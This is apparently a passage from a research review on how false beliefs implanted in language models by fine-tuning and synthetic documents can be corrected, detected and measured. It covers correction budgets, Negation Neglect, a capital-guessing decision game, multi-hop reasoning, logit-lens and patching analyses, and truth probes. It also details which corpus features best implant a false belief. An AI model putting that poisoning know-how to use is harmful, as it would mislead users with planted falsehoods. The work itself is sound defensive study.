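Gemma's result is hard to explain with the counting model, in which a preference depends only on the number of true and false statements. Suppose the original training was worth *n* true statements about a capital. After 128 false statements the model preferred the falsehood, so *n* must have been below 128. After 32 true ones it preferred the truth, so *n* + 32 must have been above 128, which means *n* was above 96. The counting model could explain the result only if *n* was between 96 and 128 for all 12 capitals, which would be quite a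 coincidence. It seems more likely that recent statements count for more, as the two-answer calculation assumes.

That calculation also predicts that the answer will flip after less than 2% of the training that implanted the falsehood. None of these experiments can test the prediction, because the models had already recovered by the first test. In the added study, that test came after 512 updates, so the answer could have flipped after 10 updates or after 400. Finding the minimum amount of training would require much more frequent tests near the start, such as after 1, 2, 4 and 8 true statements per fact.

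A count of statements is also hard to interpret without the learning rate, because each statement changes the weights more when the rate is higher. The replacement study used the same learning rate for correction as for the false training (3 × 10⁻⁶), so the two stages can be compared fairly. A developer who corrected a model at a tenth of the original rate would probably need more text.

Using far more correction than necessary can harm the model. In the early runs, Qwen and SmolLM2 became worse at predicting ordinary text during both correction and replay, even when they started from a clean control. In Llama and Gemma, fresh background text improved these predictions. The damage therefore probably came from repeatedly training on the same few texts, which a developer can avoid by mixing the corrections with plenty of new material.

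### From single sentences to synthetic documents

Both the standard SDF recipe and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) use about 20 million tokens per claim. In the added study, the false sentences about one capital came to between 24,000 and 60,000 tokens, counting all three passes, so an SDF model is trained on several hundred times as much text about its false claim.

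If the ratio from Gemma carried over, about 10,000 true documents would correct a belief that 40,000 false ones had implanted. Slocum and colleagues paid $80 for 40,000 documents, so generating 10,000 would cost about $20. At a ratio of one to one, the cost would be $80. Almost any developer could afford either amount, so the price of the text is unlikely to be an obstacle. But this estimate extrapolates very far from a result about 12 capitals in one model.

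SDF beliefs would probably need more than this. An SDF corpus teaches many supporting claims, and each may keep pulling the model back towards the false version. The capitals were also easier to correct because the false training and the correction used the same kind of short sentence, and the tests asked the model to complete similar sentences. In terms of the associative memory described earlier, the keys overlapped almost completely. To correct a belief learned from textbooks, news reports and forum threads, training would have to reach many different keys.

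Prior knowledge can make correction easier. The original Qwen model had learned its capitals well, and a cake model had learned the usual baking temperature before it was trained on the false one, so correction can draw on whatever remains of that knowledge. A model has no such knowledge of events after its cutoff, so the relevant comparison for correcting a false report about one may be the 2,000 to 10,000 documents that Slocum and colleagues typically needed to implant a belief.

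Le-Cascarino's *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal* addresses this question with an experiment on SDF itself, which is better evidence than extrapolation. The project, done for BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, first implants a belief by SDF and then tries to reverse it. It tracks how well the model distinguishes the true version from the false one through both phases. It also groups the outcomes for 34 questions, by the theme of the claim for insertion and by framing style for reversal.

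### What corrective documents should say

The evidence reviewed here includes no published comparison of different kinds of corrective documents, so advice on writing them must come from studies of how models acquire false beliefs. The clearest lesson from those studies is that corrective documents should not repeat the falsehood with a warning attached. The warnings that Slocum and colleagues tried had little effect for most claims, and a newer study measured how small the effect was.

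Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, trained Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 synthetic documents claiming that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. In one version, strongly worded notices before and after each document stated that the story was untrue. By the end of training, the model treated the claim as false in 22% of its answers, the same share as a model trained without the notices. When the documents described an invented dentist in Portland, the model trained with notices never treated him as fictional, while the model trained without them did so in 30% of answers (±20 points). Across all the claims Penman tested, models trained with notices treated the claims as false about 9% of the time.

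Researchers call this effect Negation Neglect. The same models interpret such a notice correctly when it appears in a prompt, so the failure lies in what they learn from the text during training. Penman suggests that this may happen because the notice is short, while the document it accompanies is long and develops the false story in detail. Most of the tokens the model learns to predict are then part of the false story.

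If that is right, a fact-check might still work, because an article that mentions the 450°F claim once and then explains at length why bakers use 350°F has the opposite proportions. It would also teach the model that the claim exists and is wrong, which documents that never mention the claim cannot do. A developer may want the model to learn this about a rumour like the one about arson in the Australian bushfires, since users will ask about it. Nobody outside the experiment believes the cake claim, so there is little to gain from mentioning 450°F. The corrections that restored the capitals were plain true statements, so a model can recover the right answer without reading a denial of the wrong one.

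Another of Penman's comparisons suggests adding questions with accurate answers to the articles in a corrective corpus. The method, in-context distillation, trains a model on the false documents without notices and, at the same time, on questions about the claim. On those questions, the model has to match the answers of a copy of itself whose prompt explains that the story is fictional. It then treated the Sheeran claim as false in 95% of its answers and the dentist as fictional in all of them. The documents were still false, so the difference came from the training on questions. The tests used direct questions about the claims, so they don't show whether this training would change a model's indirect reasoning.

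Penman's main proposal is a trained module, called Goggles, that alters the gradients while a model trains on false documents, so that the model learns their content as fiction. Models trained this way flagged the fiction in about 91% of answers. Preparing the module takes about 190 hours of GPU time for each combination of model and framing, and it must be in place when the model first trains on the false documents. The effect held over a run of 656 training steps on those documents, but Penman did not test whether it would last through a separate, later stage of training. Like the trimming method of Sun and colleagues, Goggles prevents a false belief but does not correct an existing one.

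In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues vary their corpus and find that consistency between documents and direct reinforcement of the claim mattered most for implanting a belief. How realistic the documents looked and how credible their sources seemed mattered less. Earlier research that they cite found that models favour sources that appear trustworthy when the training data conflict, so a credible source may still help a little. But for correcting a belief, stating the true version plainly in every document probably helps more than imitating an encyclopaedia.

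Making the documents consistent can make them less accurate, because real recipes vary. Plenty of good cakes bake at 325°F or 375°F. A corpus in which every baker used exactly 350°F would replace the false belief with a milder one, that all cakes bake at 350°F. It is better for the documents to agree on the correction (350°F is usual and 450°F is far too hot for most cakes) and to keep the ordinary variation between recipes.

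Variety also matters because it greatly helped implanted beliefs carry over to related tasks. A developer could run the same pipeline on a true universe context that covers the usual temperature, why it works, and what follows for oven software, safety rules and maintenance costs. It would help to give each supporting claim in the false context an accurate counterpart. If the false documents said that a hot oven gives a quick, even rise, some of the true ones should explain that too much heat sets the crust before the middle has risen. In the bushfire study, models could learn the inflated number and the false story about arrests separately, which suggests that correcting one part of a claim may not correct the others.

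A corpus of true documents would need the same web pages and document markers as the corpus that implanted the false belief, or the corrected model might mention the right oven temperature in unrelated answers.

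## Tests of reasoning and decisions after the answer has been corrected

After correction, a model may name the right capital but still reason badly about it. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a guessing game in which a decision depends on the model's answers. In one of their studies, corrected models named the true capital almost every time but played no better than chance. Their poor play looks more like damage to a skill than a surviving false belief. These models had learned the falsehood from short sentences about capitals, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test for a belief implanted by SDF.

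### How Guess the Capital works

In Guess the Capital, a program tries to pick a country's capital from eight city cards. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" The model isn't shown the whole board, nothing in its input indicates that its answers will be used to make a decision, and the game wasn't part of its training. The program always follows the same rule, so its pick can change only if the model's answers change.

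Each card has a codeword of seven digits, with a 1 for every question whose group of four includes that card. Any two codewords differ in exactly four places. The program compares the model's seven answers with each codeword and picks the card with the fewest mismatches. Here is an invented board for a model that has learned that the capital of France is Berlin:

| Card | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
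|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (true) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Berlin (implanted) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Madrid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cairo | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ottawa | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lima | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 have different answers for Paris and Berlin. If the model answers all seven questions as if the capital were Paris, Paris has no mismatches and every other card has four. If only its answer to question 1 follows Berlin, Paris has one mismatch and Berlin has three, so the program still picks Paris. If its answers to questions 1 and 2 follow Berlin, Paris, Berlin and Ottawa have two mismatches each, and the program picks whichever best fits the strength of the model's answers. If its answers to questions 1, 2 and 5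 follow Berlin, Berlin has one mismatch and Paris has three, so the program picks Berlin. The program therefore picks Berlin, the false capital, only if at least three of the four answers follow it, or if two do and the tie-break favours it.

Questions 3, 4 and 7 have the same right answers whether the capital is Paris or Berlin, so they help to tell a false belief from a general loss of ability. A model that believes the capital is Berlin should make errors only on the separating questions, whereas a model that has become bad at this kind of question should also fail on questions 3, 4 and 7.

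To get each answer, Tian and Rizoiu compared the log-probabilities of two fixed replies, "true" and "false". If ℓ(*S*) is the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false" for a group of cards *S*, the model's probability of a yes to question *j* is

$$p_j = \sigma\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ell(S_j) - \ell(\bar{S}_j)\right]\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function and the barred *S* is the group of the other four cards. Asking about both groups cancels out any constant preference for "true" over "false". The method also rules out invalid replies.

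### The false capital rarely reached the game

Before any correction, the game already gave a different picture from the direct answers. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country alongside the true ones. Four of them show the range, with clean controls for comparison:

| Model | False capital preferred in direct answers | False capital picked in the game (control → misled) | True capital picked in the game (control → misled) |
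|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |

Tian and Rizoiu trained six models on 4,000 false statements per country, and even then false picks rose to only 5.3–19.6%.

The smallest Qwen model showed the pattern expected from a false belief. Its accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on separating questions but rose slightly on the others, from 73.1% to 76.2%. In a separate run with 128 false statements per country, Gemma's accuracy fell on both kinds of question, from 86.8% to 73.7% on separating questions and from 89.3% to 70.2% on the others. Most of Gemma's extra mistakes therefore probably happened because it had become worse at the task itself.

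False training could also change a model's decision when its direct answer was still true. After training on 500 false statements per country, Qwen2.5-1.5B still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. But those 15 cases accounted for 12 of the 18 boards on which false training switched its pick from the true capital to the false one. Two clean models differed in this way on only 1.5 boards on average.

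### Corrected models that could no longer play

In the replacement study, where false statements replaced the true ones, the misled models picked the true capital on 81.1–93.5% of boards before correction. Correction made their direct answers true again but cut their game accuracy to 6.5–17.1%, averaging 10.8%. Picking a card at random would give 12.5%. The clean controls averaged 88.4% after the same correction.

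Tian and Rizoiu calculated the contrast Δ introduced earlier, with game accuracy as the score, to separate the effect of the true statements from that of further training. A negative value means that correction, relative to replay, lowered the misled model's accuracy more than the control's. Δ was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 percentage points in the three runs.

Correction left every misled model at 17.1% or lower, so the middle value does not mean that this run lost less of its ability. The clean models stayed above 80% under both kinds of training. For the contrast to be only −27.3, replay must have left that run's misled model at about 62% or less, at least 20 points below where it started. Both kinds of further training therefore harmed the misled model in that run, and correction harmed it more.

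The program picked the implanted capital on only 25 of 825 boards (3%), compared with about 103 expected from random picks. If the false belief had survived, the program should often have picked that capital. On 696 boards, the model preferred the true capital in all five wordings of the direct question, but the program still picked a wrong card.

The yes-or-no answers had become almost uninformative. The corrected models answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was right and 49.0% of those where it was wrong. On questions that don't depend on which capital the model believes in, their accuracy was 39.1%, compared with 86.1% for the corrected controls. A surviving belief in Berlin can't explain errors on those questions, so the models had mostly lost the ability to answer this kind of question about the countries in the study.

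The models scored well below the 50% expected from guessing on questions that don't depend on the belief. Their overall accuracy was about 50.5%, and four of every seven questions depend on which city is the capital, so they must have scored about 59% on those. A false belief would cause the reverse pattern, though it may still have left a trace in these results.

A tendency to reject any group that contains Berlin would produce this pattern. On the example board, a model that always did so would answer questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 correctly and questions 3, 4 and 7 incorrectly. A model that did so 60% of the time would score 60% on separating questions and 40% on the others, and would rarely lead the program to Berlin. Correction may therefore have taught the models to avoid the implanted city. Tian and Rizoiu did not test this explanation, which rests on totals across three runs.

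It is less clear why the skill disappeared. The damage may come from reversing the same facts twice. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes something similar for knowledge edits, where editing a fact, contradicting it and then restoring the edit brought only partial recovery. Correction also has to change a misled model's weights more than a clean control's, and larger changes can do more damage to anything else that depends on those weights. But the size of the change may not fully explain the loss, because the false training had already moved the answers just as far in the opposite direction, and game accuracy was still above 80% afterwards.

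### Milder losses and failed controls

The outcome was much milder in the added study, in which the true statements stayed in the false training corpus. The misled models' game accuracy fell from 88.8% to 82.7% with correction, and the difference between misled and clean models after correction ranged from −3.64 to +30.91 points. The controls were also unreliable. Of the six clean runs (three with correction and three with replay), three finished below 80%, the level that Tian and Rizoiu required before false training, and another finished at exactly 80%.

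Keeping the true statements in the corpus may have protected the skill, but the two studies also differed in the false capitals they assigned, the amount of false text they used and the numerical precision of the scoring. Tian and Rizoiu don't attribute the difference to the true statements alone and propose varying these conditions one at a time.

The added study gives better hints that the false belief survived correction. The models that were misled and then corrected made 143 errors, and in 31 of them (22%) the program picked the implanted capital. If errors fell evenly on the seven wrong cards, the share would be 14%. In related runs, it was 14–19% for clean models and 33–37% for uncorrected misled models. This suggests that correction removed most, but perhaps not all, of the bias towards the false capital. The evidence is weak, though, because many of the boards test the same fact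 in the same model.

Tian and Rizoiu also told the corrected models explicitly to use the implanted capital. Models that had once learned it used it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 of 165 for the corrected controls. The corrected misled models also preferred the true capital less strongly, with a median margin per run of 4.50 to 5.13, compared with 12.94 to 16.81 for the corrected controls. The false association seems to have remained easier to revive, even though it seldom decided the game.

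In a small pilot on one corrected model from this study, stating the true capital in the prompt raised the number of correct decisions from 43 to 55 of 55, while an irrelevant fact raised it only to 44. This model could still do the task, and its remaining errors came from failing to use its own knowledge of the capital. Clean and uncorrected models also improved when given the capital, so the pilot doesn't show that the earlier false training caused the weakness. Tian and Rizoiu did not run this test on the replacement models, where it would be most useful. If those models stayed near chance even when the prompt stated the capital, they would have lost the skill itself.

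Results from other models and facts are harder to use because their clean controls failed as well. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recovered the true capitals in its direct answers, but all three corrected controls fell below 80% in the game. With postal abbreviations, one of Qwen's corrected controls fell below 80%, and replay weakened the controls in two runs.

The failures were more obvious when the models had to write their decision as "A" or "B". After correction, Llama gave an invalid reply to all 768 decision prompts. Gemma made 119 correct decisions out of 192, but chose A 169 times. Models never trained on falsehoods failed in the same ways. One such Llama, after training on true statements alone, repeated one passage of its background text in reply to all 768 prompts. Someone who tested only the misled Llama could easily have blamed its failure on the false capitals.

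Practising a similar skill didn't solve the problem. Tian and Rizoiu trained one misled Gemma model on made-up symbolic tasks along with the true capitals, then tested it on two-step decisions. It got both the fact and the decision right under every variation of the prompt in 3 of 24 cases, compared with 7 of 24 without the practice. Before correction began, its score on decisions that depended on the capital had already fallen to 32 out of 96, from 94 for the clean starting model.

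### A false story without its number

The bushfire study shows which part of a false claim a correction would have to address. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on one of three texts: false Facebook posts about 183 arson arrests, corrected versions of the same posts, or neutral background text. The models trained on the corrected posts had never learned the false version, so their results do not show what training on the truth would do to a model that had.

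The false posts made up only 1.76% of the training text, yet they led to the 15 assertions of arson arrests mentioned earlier. The corrected posts led to three such assertions. Thirteen of the 15 came in reply to the ten prompts, out of twelve, that never mentioned arson. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183. Others reported 13 or 133 arrests, so a developer who searched the answers for "183" would miss more than half of the false claims.

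About a quarter of the way through training, the model gave the false count of 183 in 22 of 48 replies to questions about the number of people charged. By the end it did so in only three, and 15 of the 22 had changed to 133. Tian and Rizoiu checked each reply against two thresholds, 50 and 100, as if an official had to act when the count exceeded them. The true count of 24 exceeds neither. Wrong decisions still rose from 78 to 86 out of 96, because 133 leads to the same decisions as 183.

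Not all of those errors came from the posts. Models trained on neutral text also drifted towards 133 and ended with 68 wrong decisions, while models trained on the corrected posts ended with 48. None of the final models reported 24, so a decision could be right only if some other number happened to fall below the threshold. This small model didn't learn the accurate figure even from accurate posts. When asked to describe the events, models trained on the corrected posts gave a wrong number of people charged in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as models trained on the false posts (17 of 36).

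A second experiment varied the number and the legal wording separately. Each row below covers 12 answers from three training runs.

| Number in the passages | Legal wording | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0% | 41.7% |
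| 183 | arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Which story the models told depended almost entirely on the wording. Models trained on the arrest wording never described the 24 people as charged over deliberately lit fires, whereas models trained on the charge wording did so in at least half of their answers. A corrective corpus that replaced 183 with 24 but still spoke of arson arrests would therefore leave the misleading account in place. It would need to explain repeatedly, as a separate point, that police had charged 24 people and had cautioned or taken other legal action against the rest.

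### Reasoning in several steps

A multi-hop question requires a model to combine two facts, such as which city is a country's capital and which currency that city uses. Tian and Rizoiu tested misled models that had received no correction on 231 such questions about currencies and continents. The models gave the false city's currency or continent on 63 questions when they had to name the capital first, but on only one when they had to give just the final answer. One model wrote that Chile's capital was Berlin and the currency was the euro, but answered "Chilean peso" when asked only for the currency.

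The comparison suggests that correcting the direct answer could help a good deal when a model writes out its reasoning, because the false capital entered these answers when the model wrote it down. It doesn't prove that silent reasoning is unaffected by the falsehood, since a model asked only for the currency can skip the capital. It also leaves open whether correction reaches silent reasoning.

Work on newly taught facts gives some reason to worry that a corrected model may recall the true answer but fail to use it in silent reasoning. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship. The models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time. But when they had to use a new fact to reach another, such as the head of state of the person's country, they were right only about 30% of the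 time. They were right 51–54% of the time on the same chains of facts when using their original knowledge.

Shi traced the failure to where the network processes the phrase for the intermediate fact, here the person's country. In most questions, the representation of that phrase partway through the network was still closer to the old country than to the new one. Replacing it with the one the model forms when reading the new country's name raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions from 21–28% to about 55%. The models could still do the second step, but the fine-tuning had taught them to state the new country without using it in that step.

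A correction made of short true statements might fail in the same way, with the model stating 350°F but still using 450°F in indirect reasoning. Shi trained on one sentence per fact and six paraphrases, which is far narrower than an SDF corpus. Adding practice questions written by another model left accuracy at 27–34%. An extra training term that pulled the intermediate representation towards the new entity raised accuracy to 62–71%. Correction may be easier than teaching a new fact, because the model once used the true version in its reasoning and may still have those connections. Nobody seems to have run multi-hop tests on a model after correcting an implanted belief.

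Correction can also replace the old error with a new one. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) looks at a model with the false belief that "at most 9" means strictly below 9. The corrective training used only cases where this belief gives the wrong answer. For example, three numbers in the list 3, 5, 9, 12 are at most 9, but the false rule counts two. The model learned to count one more number than the false rule does, which gives the right answer for such lists. In the list 3, 5, 12, however, this gives three. The right answer is two, which the old belief would have given.

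This replacement rule appeared in all four training runs. The model was learning a counting rule rather than a fact, and it learned from whether its final answers were correct rather than from documents. But a model could make a similar error after a false factual belief is corrected. After training on thousands of documents that advise against baking at 450°F, it might recommend too cool an oven for pizza. Tests should therefore include cases where the implanted answer is right.

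### The missing experiment on synthetic documents

No published study seems to have corrected a belief implanted by SDF and then repeated the practical tasks, indirect questions and Fermi estimates that Slocum and colleagues used to measure belief depth. Le-Cascarino's project does reverse SDF beliefs, but it measures how well a model distinguishes the true version from the false one. This is close to asking a direct question, and the results on capitals show that answers to direct questions can be poor predictors of performance on a task.

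The experiment would first have to confirm that the falsehood affects how the model does the tasks. In the game it rarely did, so there was little false belief for correction to remove. SDF has done much better in Slocum and colleagues' tests, but not in every study. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's sentiment on closely related questions but not its behaviour on practical tasks.

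If the cake model passed this check and wrote smart-oven code that assumed 450°F, the researchers would compare it with a clean control trained on equally synthetic but accurate documents. One copy of each model would receive correction and another would receive replay. The researchers would test all four copies repeatedly as the direct answers recovered, to see whether the oven code was corrected at the same time, later or never. They could also compare two corrective corpora of the same size, one made of paraphrases and the other of varied documents, to test whether paraphrases correct only the direct answers.

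To separate a surviving belief from general damage, the experiment would also need tasks of the same kind that don't depend on the cake temperature. Code for a washing machine would do, or a maintenance budget for a laundry. Some prompts should supply the right temperature, as in Tian and Rizoiu's pilot, and others should concern food that really does need a very hot oven. The results would then point to different causes:

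| Result, compared with the corrected control | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| 450°F keeps appearing in cake tasks, while washing-machine code is normal | a surviving belief |
| Oven code and washing-machine code are both worse, and 450°F is rare | general damage |
| Cake tasks are worse, but recover when the prompt gives the temperature | difficulty retrieving the true fact |
| The model avoids 450°F even for pizza | overcorrection |

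*What happens when you train models on false facts* includes 20 "downstream beliefs" for each of three false facts implanted by SDF. These are claims that should seem more likely to a model that accepts the false fact. Asking a corrected model about them would show whether it still believes the consequences of a false fact after it has stopped believing the fact itself.

The original scoring would have to change to report the number of unusable answers next to the rate of false ones, for both the corrected model and the clean control. Slocum and colleagues left ambiguous answers out of their rates, which works for an undamaged model. But a corrected model that could no longer write oven code might produce mostly unusable answers, and leaving those out could make the few that remained look like a successful correction. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected Llama, with its 768 invalid decisions, would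 have had no score under that method.

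## Measurements inside the model after false training and after correction

A corrected model can give the same answers as a clean control even when the scores behind those answers differ widely. In Tian and Rizoiu's added study, both kinds of model preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons after correction, but the misled models preferred it by smaller margins and adopted the false capital more readily when told to use it. A surviving trace of the falsehood could explain both results, but so could other things, and both results come from the models' outputs. Other researchers have measured activations inside models with false beliefs, but nobody seems to have published such measurements for a model given a false belief by SDF and then corrected.

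### What the scores show after correction

The corrected misled models' median margins of 4.50 to 5.13, reported earlier, mean that they assigned the true capital roughly 90 to 170 times the probability of the implanted one, per token. For the corrected controls, with median margins of 12.94 to 16.81, the ratio was roughly 400,000 to 20 million.

Chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap, even with only three runs per group. What the gap means is less clear. The implanted capital may have kept some extra support, or the true capital may not have regained all of its own. Slow learning alone would also produce a gap. The two-answer calculation given earlier implies that moving the margin from 5 to 13 takes about 2,900 times as much training as moving it from 0 to 5. The gap could therefore remain after any correction within a developer's budget, even if the false training had only lowered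 the starting point.

A third city would help distinguish these explanations. If the model was falsely trained that Berlin is the capital of France, researchers could compare Berlin's score with that of Madrid, which the model was never taught as France's capital. If Berlin scored higher relative to Madrid than it does in the clean control, that would be a specific trace of the falsehood. If both cities' scores had moved equally closer to that of Paris, that would show only a weaker preference for the true answer.

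When told to use the implanted capital, Berlin, in the guessing game, the corrected misled models did so on 76% of boards and the corrected controls on 44%. The controls had never learned the false capital, so much of the 76% is probably ordinary obedience to the instruction. The 32-point difference suggests that the false training still had an effect, but that effect might only be a weaker preference for Paris, which could make a model more likely to accept any wrong capital. Telling both groups to use Madrid would test this, since a stored link between France and Berlin should make only Berlin easier to adopt.

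### Where false training changes the answer

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, studied where in the network a false answer replaces the true one. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 facts. Some texts gave the true answer to a question (the cheetah is the fastest animal) and others gave a chosen false one (the tiger). The texts imitated news reports, encyclopaedia entries, forum posts, social media and academic writing, so they were closer to an SDF corpus than the short sentences about capitals were. But there were at most about 240,000 tokens per fact, compared with 20 million in the standard SDF recipe.

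When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. When half were false, the rate was 27–33%, and when at least 90% were false, it exceeded 55%. The share of answers that matched neither version changed little, so the training mostly replaced true answers with false ones.

Churina and colleagues then used a technique called the logit lens. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the representation it receives, and normally converts only the last representation into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies that final conversion to the earlier layers too. At layer ℓ it gives

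$$\Delta_\ell = z_\ell(\text{true}) - z_\ell(\text{false}),$$

where *z* is the score of an answer's first token. This is the margin the model would have if it stopped at that layer.

In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the average margin stayed near zero through the middle of the network, and the large changes came after about layer 25. At the last layer, the margin was −7.3 when all the texts were false, −4.5 when 90% were, −1.5 when half were, and between +3 and +4 when 10% were. On the cheetah question, a misled model still favoured the true answer at layer 24, switched to the tiger around layer 28 and ended with a margin of −11.5.

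Churina and colleagues suggest that the misled model retrieves the right answer and then fails to maintain it. The cheetah question fits this account well, but the averages less so. The middle layers showed little preference on average, and when most of the texts were true, the strong preference for the truth also appeared late. The logit lens may only detect a preference for the true or the false answer in late layers, wherever the model stores the fact. The timing also varied between questions. When asked for the striped relative of the horse, a misled model switched from zebra to okapi as early as layer 9.

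The comparison model in the cheetah example had already been through 100 steps of the same training, and some models gave false answers by then. In a separate comparison, activations changed in the first layers as well as the last, and the change in the first layers was largest when all the texts were false.

After the false training, the model answered correctly less often in both English and Russian. Its English answers moved towards the implanted falsehood, while its Russian answers more often matched neither the true version nor the false one. The training apparently weakened the true answer more widely than it established the false one. A developer who corrects a model in English might therefore also check it in another language.

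### What activation patching can prove

Activation patching tests which parts of a network can change an answer. The researchers run a clean model on a question and save its internal state at one layer, at the last token of the prompt. They then run the misled model on the same question, replace its state at that layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. Churina and colleagues counted an answer as rescued if its margin was negative before the patch and zero or positive afterwards.

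Patching restored up to 56.8% of the flipped answers. Patches in the early layers did little, and the best results in the 3-billion-parameter model came from layers 29 to 36, especially the last two. Replacing three neighbouring layers worked no better overall than replacing the best single layer.

Restoring the true answer with a patch doesn't show that the misled model still stores the truth, because the patch itself may have supplied it. Suppose the saved state came from a model that had learned that the capital of France was Madrid. Patching it into a late layer could make the misled model answer "Madrid", but that wouldn't be evidence that the misled model had already stored that answer. At the last layer, the next token depends only on the state that the patch replaces, so the patch more or less copies in the clean model's answer.

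If patching a clean representation into the misled model corrects its answer, the layers after the patch can still use that representation properly. If an early patch fails and a late one works, the layers in between probably help produce the false answer. These results help locate the change, but they provide little evidence about whether the true association survives in the misled model's weights.

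Churina and colleagues also conclude that strongly held falsehoods resist patching, but the correlation they report seems to show the opposite. In the larger of the two models they patched, the correlation between an answer's original margin and its gain from patching was −0.74, so the more strongly the model preferred the falsehood, the further the patch moved it. This would be expected if the patch replaces the model's answer with a clean one, because a very wrong answer has further to move.

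Churina and colleagues also used a method that needs no borrowed activations. They switched off individual attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) and measured how the margin changed. A few heads had large effects, mostly in the late layers of the 3-billion-parameter model. If switching off one head made a misled model answer "cheetah", the information would have to come from the misled model itself. The average changes in margin they report don't show how often this happened. Researchers could usefully run the reverse test on a corrected model, looking for heads whose removal brings back "tiger" and checking whether removing the same heads from a corrected clean control also produces that answer.

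### Truth probes and the plausibility of the claim

Slocum and colleagues found that how a linear probe classifies an SDF belief depends on how plausible the claim is. They trained the standard probe on activations from layer 35 of each edited Llama 70B model, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They counted a question about the claim towards the implanted belief only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

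The stricter probe tested for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one Llama 3.1 8B model and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the other, repeating this for each topic. Including the implanted true facts made it harder for the probe to succeed just by detecting synthetic training.

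| Implanted claim | Standard probe | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | mostly classified as true | failed to detect any as false |
| Event before the cutoff | mostly classified as true | failed to detect 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | mostly classified as true | generally detected as false |
| Egregious falsehood | less often classified as true | generally detected as false |

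Even when the stricter probe detects a falsehood, the model may not disbelieve it. Slocum and colleagues broke one such probe down into simpler features and found that some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have responded to those words.

This complicates the use of probes after correction, because the corrective documents would be synthetic too. If they repeatedly described 350°F as a surprising discovery, the model could represent the true temperature with the same internal mark as the false one. A stricter probe might then flag the true answer in a model that had fully recovered. Writing the corrective documents plainly, without presenting the temperature as surprising, would reduce this problem. Training a clean control on the same documents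 would show whether it remained.

False training may also blur the distinction between true and false statements in general. The informal study that supplied the earlier lists of downstream beliefs implanted three egregious claims in Llama models with about 3 and 8 billion parameters. Its probe used the direction between the average activations of true and false statements about Spanish translations. In the original 8-billion-parameter model, the probe gave the true statements in a set of 40 simple true and false ones an average probability 0.88 higher than the false statements. After SDF, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the implanted claim. It stayed at 0.88 or 0.89 after training on either of two sets of ordinary conversations.

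Those controls suggest that the false content caused the damage, but training on mathematical reasoning also reduced the gap, to 0.75. A change of subject or style can therefore reduce the gap as much as some false claims do. True synthetic documents would have made a better control.

The same study found that a belief may change inside the model without changing the beliefs that follow from it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's average probability for the cake claims rose from 0.09 to 0.47, while the probability for related beliefs stayed about the same. In the smaller model, both rose substantially. After correction, a probe applied only to the corrected claim could likewise fail to show what had happened to related beliefs.

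### Traces of the training topic

Fine-tuning can leave a trace in a model's activations on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examines 33 models, including 20 made by SDF with five false facts. The method runs each model and the model it was fine-tuned from on 10,000 ordinary texts, takes the difference between their activations at the middle layer, and averages it at each of the first five tokens. These averages can be converted into words or added to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes.

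For a small Gemma model trained on false cake-baking documents, the most probable word decoded from the activation difference was "Culinary". When the researchers added this difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began writing about a cake-baking method. An investigator language model correctly inferred that the training was about technical cooking instruction, but a grader gave its description 3 out of 5. Across the whole study, investigators with access to the activation differences were more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as those who could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

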